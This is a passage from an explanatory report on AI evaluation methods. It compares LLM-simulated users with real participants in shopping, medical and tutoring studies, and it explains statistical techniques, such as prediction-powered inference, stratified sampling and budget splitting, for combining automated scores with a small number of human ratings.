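The prompted models wrote two to four times as much as real people, gave far more positive feedback and included more personal details about the users they were simulating. Giving a model a detailed character to play made some of these differences larger. GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 2,102 words when it played a character invented for the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes.

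The real users had mostly talked to other assistants, so some of the simulated users' extra praise may have been for better answers. Liu and colleagues also kept only conversations with at least four turns on one task, which leaves out people who were satisfied sooner. Neither problem easily explains why the simulated users wrote so much more. Since the real users were unscripted and unpaid, role-play cannot be the main reason why simulated users are wordier and more agreeable than participants. The study did not measure success, so it doesn't show whether the 63.6% on τ-bench would be higher or lower with real customers.

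UserLM-8b was the closest to real people here, although it did poorly on τ-bench. It had an advantage because it was trained on one of the two collections these conversations came from. The tasks also suited it better, since open-ended chats don't require it to remember a detailed script. A team should therefore choose a simulator that has done well on the kind of conversation the team is evaluating, even if another has better results elsewhere.

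### Shoppers with a good and a bad assistant

Researchers need people's reactions to both good and bad assistants to find out whether simulated users can tell them apart. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) asked 897 paid participants to shop for clothes that suited their own taste. Without telling them, the researchers sent about four in five conversations to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread requests, searched poorly and interrupted with fun facts. Over 4,146 conversations, participants reported frustration in 16% of turns with the bad assistant and 6% with the good one, and satisfaction in 23% and 38% respectively.

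The researchers tested three simulated shoppers built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it that it could get annoyed and leave. The second also saw three similar human conversations before each message. They trained the third on the human conversations. The first shopper mostly stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant, according to *ConvApparel*, Google's announcement of the work (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

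The other two simulated shoppers did better, even when their examples or training came only from conversations with the good assistant. With the bad assistant, they showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations. The trained shopper accepted the bad assistant's recommendations about as often as people did. Its training included no assistant that behaved this way, so the result is good evidence that a simulator can learn something general about how people react.

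The trained shopper was still easy to recognise as a simulator. A detector trained on human and simulated conversations classified 99% of new ones correctly, and a simple program using only words and pairs of words classified 92% correctly. By contrast, two random groups of human conversations were nearly indistinguishable on most of the measured behaviours. As on τ-bench, a simulator's writing could be clearly artificial while some of its decisions were realistic.

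An automated rater also gave the good assistant higher satisfaction ratings, but it exaggerated the difference. Its ratings were an unreliable guide to how individual shoppers felt, with a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the shoppers' own ratings. Human third-party raters did no better, at 0.16, although their ratings agreed fairly well with the automated rater's, at 0.58. Much of what the shoppers felt was not visible in the text. Asking students directly is a better way to learn how they feel, since paying other people to read the transcripts may add little.

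The simulators that used human data therefore ranked the assistants as real people did, but they did not match the size of the difference. The researchers had made one assistant bad on purpose, though, and two real versions of a tutor would differ much less. The team can use a deliberately bad tutor as a minimum test. If its simulated students rate a tutor that ignores their questions as highly as a normal one, the team should not rely on them to choose between versions A and B.

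### Patients who had to act on the advice

The gap can be larger when the user has to use the assistant's answer to do something. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. The participants had to name possible causes and choose the right kind of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Most used one of three assistants (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

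The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the assistants, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with an assistant | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

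The simulated patients came closer to human results at naming conditions than the assistants did alone, but they still named a relevant condition almost twice as often as people did. They were no closer to people than the assistants alone at choosing care. Their choices of care also varied too little compared with those of real participants, who made different choices even with the same problem and the same assistant. For 26 of the 30 combinations of assistant and medical problem, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

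Simulation was only slightly better at showing which problems people would find difficult. When choosing care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on problems where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. This somewhat understates the agreement, because nearly all the simulated scores were 0 or 100% and human scores could not spread out as far. When naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. The comparison was between medical problems, so it does not test whether simulated patients would rank the three assistants correctly.

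The transcripts help explain the low human scores. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the assistant needed, and the person added more later in only 7 of those. The assistants still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of all conversations, but roughly half of these correct suggestions never reached the person's final answer. The assistants typically offered two or more possibilities, most of them wrong, and people were poor at picking the right one.

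The prompt described GPT-4o as having no medical knowledge, but prompting does not remove what a model has learned, so GPT-4o could probably recognise the correct suggestion more easily than a layperson.

Simulated patients also could not have revealed the study's most important result, that people did better without these assistants. The control group, which worked without one, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. A language model would have been a poor substitute for that group because it can often name the condition from the description alone. The participants were imagining their symptoms, and the assistants date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to patients using current models. But better medical knowledge alone may not close the gap, since the 2024 assistants already did well when they had the full description.

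### Assistants that seem human

In a study of how human-like assistants seem, simulated conversations gave results in the same direction as conversations with real people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the simulated user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants. Three language models checked the replies for behaviours such as claiming to have feelings or a body, and a program counted words like "I". For 9 of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test with single questions would have missed many of them.

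To check whether these counts matched people's perceptions, the researchers instructed one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show many of the behaviours and another to show few. The simulated conversations confirmed that the two versions differed in this way. Then 1,101 people each talked to one of the versions for 10 to 20 minutes. On average, they rated the first version's human-likeness at 4.0 out of 5 and the second's at 3.25. They also described the first version in slightly more human terms in writing afterwards.

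The two versions ranked in the same order with real people as with simulated users, but this was an easy test because the researchers had built them to differ. The experiment does not show whether people would notice the small differences between the four ordinary assistants, which had similar profiles. It also does not test whether simulated results predict absolute ratings, since a count of behaviours does not indicate how human an assistant will seem on a five-point scale.

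This kind of result may carry over to real people more easily because it depends mostly on the assistant. An assistant told to talk about its feelings will probably do so with almost anyone, whereas the medical results depended on what people chose to mention and which advice they followed. If that explanation is right, the team can use simulated students to measure how often version B asks a question, but it needs real students to find out whether the questions help them learn.

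## Correcting many automated scores with a few human ones

Automated scores can make a human study cheaper even if they are biased. If a team has both human and automated scores for a small random sample of conversations, it can measure how far off the automated scores are and use that to correct the automated scores for a much larger set of conversations.

### When a biased score beats a noisy one

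Mean squared error, which is squared bias plus variance, shows when a large but biased simulation beats a small study with real students. For the two maths tutors, whose scores have an assumed standard deviation of 2 points, n human-rated conversations per tutor give the difference between their averages a squared error of

2σ²/n = 8/n

Suppose the simulated students get that difference wrong by 0.3 points. If we ignore random error in the simulation, their squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, however many conversations the team runs. Human ratings become more accurate than that only above about 89 conversations per tutor, so a team that can afford only 50 would get a better estimate from the simulator.

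However, the team has to know the 0.3. To measure it for these two tutors, the team would need the difference between them in real students' ratings, and with 89 conversations per tutor that difference itself has a standard error of 0.3. Once the team has enough human ratings to tell that the bias is small, it no longer needs the simulator. It could rely on the bias found in earlier comparisons, but only if the new tutors resemble the old ones.

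The method with the smaller error can also make the worse decision. If version B is really half a point better, a simulator that is off by 0.3 in either direction still picks it every time, while 89 students per tutor would pick it about 95% of the time. But if version B is only 0.2 points better and the simulator's error favours version A, the simulator always picks A, while the students would still pick B three times in four.

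This argument comes from Wei and Jia (2021), who applied it to machine translation in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*. They compared 1,324 pairs of translation systems to see how often people and automated metrics would pick the worse one. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, was as accurate as 600 human judgments per system. They also mention a translation contest in which the first human evaluation of two systems disagreed with most metrics, but a second agreed with those metrics.

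The advantage of automated scores depends on their bias being small. Even with unlimited text to score, the best metric would have picked the worse system in about 29% of 136 pairs of summarisation systems. Wei and Jia also assume that human judgments are unbiased, but their ratings came from crowdworkers and researchers, and professional linguists sometimes rank translations differently.

A bias that affects both tutors equally cancels in a comparison, so the 0.3 points in the example must be an error that differs between them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how badly unequal bias can distort a ranking. Suppose an old model's answers serve as the key for a set of yes-or-no questions. Each new model correctly answers every question the old one did, plus some that the old one got wrong. Every improvement contradicts the key, so the best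 new model gets the lowest score. A rater that makes algebra mistakes could penalise the better maths tutor in the same way.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose schools have been trying out version B, and the team has transcripts of 2,000 real sessions. An automated rater gives them an average of 8.1. A teacher scores a random 100 and gives an average of 7.2, while the automated rater's average for those 100 is 7.9. The rater is therefore about 0.7 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

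8.1 + (7.2 − 7.9) = 7.4

This is higher than the teacher's own average because the automated scores suggest that the 100 sessions were slightly worse than usual.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It removes the automated rater's average error whatever the cause, including a bias toward long answers or text from a related model. It works only if the 100 sessions are a random sample. If the teacher picks sessions that look interesting, or only some students choose to leave a rating, the correction may be biased.

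The correction does not remove the random error that comes from having only 100 human ratings, but it can reduce it. The general form is

estimate = H̄ₙ + w · (Ḡ_N − Ḡₙ)

where H̄ₙ and Ḡₙ are the average human and automated scores of the n sessions that have both, Ḡ_N is the average automated score of the large set, and w is a weight. With w = 1, this is the calculation above. If the large set is practically unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

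(σ_H² − 2w·r·σ_H·σ_G + w²·σ_G²) / n

where σ_H and σ_G are the standard deviations of the human and automated scores, and r is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when w = r·σ_H/σ_G, which gives

(1 − r²) · σ_H²/n

Without the correction, the mean of n human ratings has a variance of σ_H²/n, so the correction reduces the number of ratings needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between human and automated scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the team needs 25% fewer ratings per tutor, or 189 instead of 252. With a correlation of 0.7, it needs 49% fewer, or 129.

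The weight matters when the automated rater is poor. If a team simply subtracts the average error (w = 1) and the human and automated scores are equally spread, the variance is 2(1 − r)·σ_H²/n, which is higher than with human ratings alone whenever r is below 0.5. The best weight avoids this by shrinking towards zero as the correlation falls, but the team has to estimate it from a limited number of ratings, which adds some error.

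The set of automated scores doesn't have to be enormous. Kim calculates that if r² is 0.70 (a correlation of 0.84), 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 automated ones are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. Even with unlimited automated ratings, matching that precision would take at least 60 human ratings.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares two systems by applying the correction to the difference between their scores on the same input. The share of human ratings saved is then the squared correlation between the human and automated score differences. The automated rater therefore has to detect which problems version B handled better than version A, and it no longer helps to detect that logarithms are harder than fractions.

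Gao and colleagues tested this on six sets of translations that already had human scores for every output. With scores from one language-model rater alone, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. Giving the two systems different inputs increased the variance of the corrected estimates by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. The increase may be smaller for tutoring, because two students' sessions on the same problem can differ much more than two translations of the same sentence.

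### Which correlation to use

The formula uses the correlation between the scores of single conversations. In SimulatorArena, the scores from simulated students with profiles had a correlation of 0.36 with people's scores for single conversations, which gives a saving of 13%. Across 27 groups of conversations the correlation was 0.77, but squaring that would overstate the saving at 59%, because averaging within groups removes most of the variation between students that makes so many human ratings necessary.

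The saving may be even smaller than 13%. The single-conversation correlation covers nine assistants, so part of it probably reflects good assistants scoring better than bad ones with both people and simulated students. That part does not help to estimate one assistant's average. The profiles also drew on the conversations they were meant to predict. Without profiles, the correlation was 0.27 and the saving would be 7%.

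An automated rater can predict a student's score more easily than a simulated session can, because the rater reads the student's own transcript. If the student said they were confused, the rater can lower its score for that session. The team can give a simulated student the same problem, but it cannot reproduce a particular student's misreading of a minus sign. Simulated and real scores therefore correlate only because some problems are harder than others. If differences between problems account for 10% of the variation in students' scores, the r² between simulated and real scores cannot exceed 0.10, even if the team simulates each problem a hundred times and averages the results.

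Correcting an automated rater's scores for simulated sessions by its error on real transcripts doesn't account for differences between simulated and real students. Suppose the rater scores every session 0.7 points too high, and simulated students are so cooperative that their sessions deserve scores 0.5 points higher than real ones. Subtracting 0.7 leaves the estimate 0.5 points too high. To remove both errors, the team has to subtract the simulated session's score from the real student's score on the same problem, although these scores are less correlated than two ratings of the same transcript.

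Automated raters therefore save the most when a team already has many real conversations, for example from a released product.

### Why the saving rarely exceeds half

Dorner and colleagues prove that when an automated rater is no more accurate than the model it judges, correction can at best halve the number of human ratings needed. This limit holds even when the rater agrees closely with people. Suppose a tutor gives a correct solution in 90 of 100 sessions. The rater flags ten sessions as wrong, but only five of them are, and it misses the other five errors. It is right about 90 sessions, the same number as a rater that calls every session correct. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so correction reduces the number of human ratings needed by 20%.

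The proof assumes that each human score is 0 or 1, that the team chooses which items people rate completely at random, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also assumes that the automated rater agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model succeeds at its own task. For the correction described above, Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to raters that give a probability instead of a yes or no. If the rater makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to four.

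In their tests, correction could usually add less than doubling the number of human ratings would. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged which of two answers an expert would prefer, some of the possible gains came close to a doubling but none exceeded it. On multiple-choice questions, the main exception was a strong judge assessing Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Earlier studies they cite rarely found correction to be worth more than 50% extra human ratings, which is the same as needing a third fewer.

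Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) got even less encouraging results with right-or-wrong answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, they had eight models check one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, but using its checks would have required four times as many human labels as doing without them. The best result came from GPT-5.5 checking the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

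The formula is partly responsible for the poor results. Choi and colleagues estimate how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers, then use those rates to work back from its overall acceptance rate to the model's accuracy. If the judge distinguishes correct from incorrect answers poorly, this calculation magnifies every error. The weighted correction would have given such a judge little weight. Even so, the worst-performing combinations show that a judge accuracy of 84% guarantees little.

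The factor-of-two theorem fits a maths tutor best when the tutor is scored on whether its solution was correct. It doesn't fit a student's satisfaction score from 1 to 10, which is not binary and has no correct answer against which to compare the tutor's ability with the automated rater's. It also rarely applies to pairwise comparisons between similar tutors. If people prefer version B in 57% of pairs, the theorem covers only automated raters that agree with them 50% to 57% of the time, and a useful rater agrees more often. When two tutors are evenly matched and the rater's mistakes favour neither, 80% agreement gives a correlation of 0.6 and saves 36% of the human ratings. Saving half takes about 85% agreement.

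For subjective scores, disagreement between people sets a more relevant limit. An automated rater that reads a transcript can predict only the part of a person's score that depends on the transcript, not how strict that person is. In the film recommendation study, differences between dialogues accounted for 30% of the variation in single satisfaction ratings, so even a perfect automated rater could have reduced the number of human ratings needed by at most 30%. For rapport, the limit would have been 15%.

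Scores from people who held the conversation themselves can be even harder to predict. In Google's shopping study, an automated rater's satisfaction scores had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the shoppers' own. If the ordinary correlation was similar, the correction would reduce the number of shopper ratings needed by about 3%.

### Grouping conversations before people rate them

A team can also use automated scores before anyone rates a conversation. It sorts the 2,000 sessions by automated score, divides them into ten groups, and has the teacher rate the same share of each group, chosen at random. The estimate is the average of the teacher's scores, with each group weighted by its size. The automated scores don't enter the final calculation, so bias in them cannot bias the estimate.

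Grouping the sessions works for the same reason as the correction. A random sample of 100 sessions may include too many bad ones. Grouping largely prevents this, while the correction adjusts for it afterwards.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much benefit correction adds once a team has grouped its items. They used four collections that people had already rated in full, three of preferences between chatbot answers and one of question-answering systems. They hid the human ratings, selected a quarter of them to reveal using each method, and compared the resulting estimates with the results from all the ratings.

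On the preference data, sampling without the ten groups gave a mean squared error 7 to 62% higher than sampling with them. For most of the 19 question-answering systems, the error was more than twice as high. After grouping, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.00 to 5.27%. Liu and colleagues needed all the human ratings to find that correction, and a real team would not have them. Corrections fitted to the available ratings made the preference estimates slightly worse.

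This happens because all the sessions in one group have nearly the same automated score. Once the teacher has rated a fair share of each group, the scores add little information about which sessions the sample over-represents. With fewer groups, the scores within each vary more, so a correction can help more. Small studies need fewer groups because each group should contain several human ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten groups, or fewer when the budget is small.

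Sending people the conversations about which the automated rater is least certain is an unreliable way to save more. Across the 19 question-answering systems, its effect on the error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the automated rater rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly good, so the method cut the human ratings for that group from 25 to 5. People approved of only 77% of those answers, and five ratings were too few to measure that rate well.

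Kim's calculations suggest that the potential gain is modest even when a team knows exactly where the rater is reliable. If r² is 0.8 for one kind of conversation and 0.1 for another, giving more human ratings to the second kind saves up to 12.9%, but it saves barely 2% if the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

Concentrating human ratings on uncertain items can also make it harder to identify the best system. With 250 ratings for each of 19 question-answering systems, this approach made the scores of 13 systems more accurate but lowered the chance of identifying the best one from 99.1% to 97.2%. Errors in two systems' scores partly cancel when people rate both on the same questions, and they cancelled less when the ratings were concentrated on uncertain items.

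More elaborate methods update the choice of items as human ratings come in. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a confidence interval that stays valid even if the team stops collecting ratings as soon as the interval is narrow enough. On data from Chatbot Arena, this method needed about 870 human ratings for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the strongest competing method. A team that wants to check its results every day may find this worth the extra complexity. Otherwise, the simple grouped sample is a good place to start.

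### Splitting a budget

The remaining question is how many ratings of each kind to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the split that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget. The automated rater scores every conversation, and people score a random share p of them. If the team first rescales the automated scores to predict the human ones as well as possible, the best share is

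p = √( (c_a/c_h) · (1 − r²)/r² )

where c_a is the cost of an automated score and c_h the cost of a human one. The share rises when automated scores become more expensive or less accurate. If r² is below c_a/(c_a + c_h), the team should use only people.

Suppose both tutors have been used in schools and the team has several thousand unrated sessions with each. A teacher paid $40 an hour takes 15 minutes to score a session, so each teacher score costs $10, while an automated score costs 1.3 cents. If teachers did all the scoring, 252 ratings per tutor would cost $2,520. The table shows the cheapest way to reach the same precision for one tutor.

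| Correlation with the teacher's scores | Automated scores | Teacher's ratings | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,020 | 232 | $2,350 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3,090 | 193 | $1,970 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 3,620 | 133 | $1,380 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 2,950 | 51 | $550 | 78% |

Nearly all the money still goes to the teachers. In the third row, the automated scores cost $47 out of $1,380. The number of automated scores also matters little. If the team had only 1,000 sessions per tutor, it would need 147 teacher ratings instead of 133.

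The upper rows are more realistic. If teachers agree with each other only as well as the film raters did on satisfaction, the correlation cannot exceed 0.55, and the team can save at most about 27%. At the same correlation of 0.5, using a physician who charges $45 per rating hardly changes the percentage saved, but it raises the saving from $550 to about $2,670 per assistant.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for checking afterwards whether a team split its budget well between human ratings and automated scores. The human correction's share of the variance should equal the human ratings' share of the budget. If the correction's share is larger, the team should have bought more human ratings. The paper's own study had expensive reference labels for 5% of its items, while about 17% would have satisfied the rule. The 5% was still enough to rank the systems with 94% accuracy at a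 fourteenth of the cost of labelling every item, so a team that only needs a ranking may not need the most precise split.

All these calculations require the correlation, which the team doesn't know in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of estimating it. The first was to have the expensive rater score the first 200 items, but doing that for each tutor would take more of the teacher's ratings than the last three rows of the table require. The second was to use values from earlier comparisons of similar models, which gave larger gains in their tests. A team without such data can instead group its sessions by automated score, which needs no estimate of the correlation.

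In their main test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts and reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the expensive rater was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate it. The test shows that the method works when the two raters are closely related, but it is weak evidence of how many human ratings the method would save.

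If the tutor is unreleased, the team has no logs and would have to use simulated students. A simulated session costs 14 cents, and a usable session with a real student costs $9.52. With SimulatorArena's single-conversation correlation of 0.36, the best split for each tutor is 730 simulated sessions and 230 real ones, instead of 252 real ones alone. This lowers the cost of the whole comparison from about $4,800 to $4,580, or 5%. Simulated students without profiles have a correlation of 0.27, which reduces the saving to about $40.
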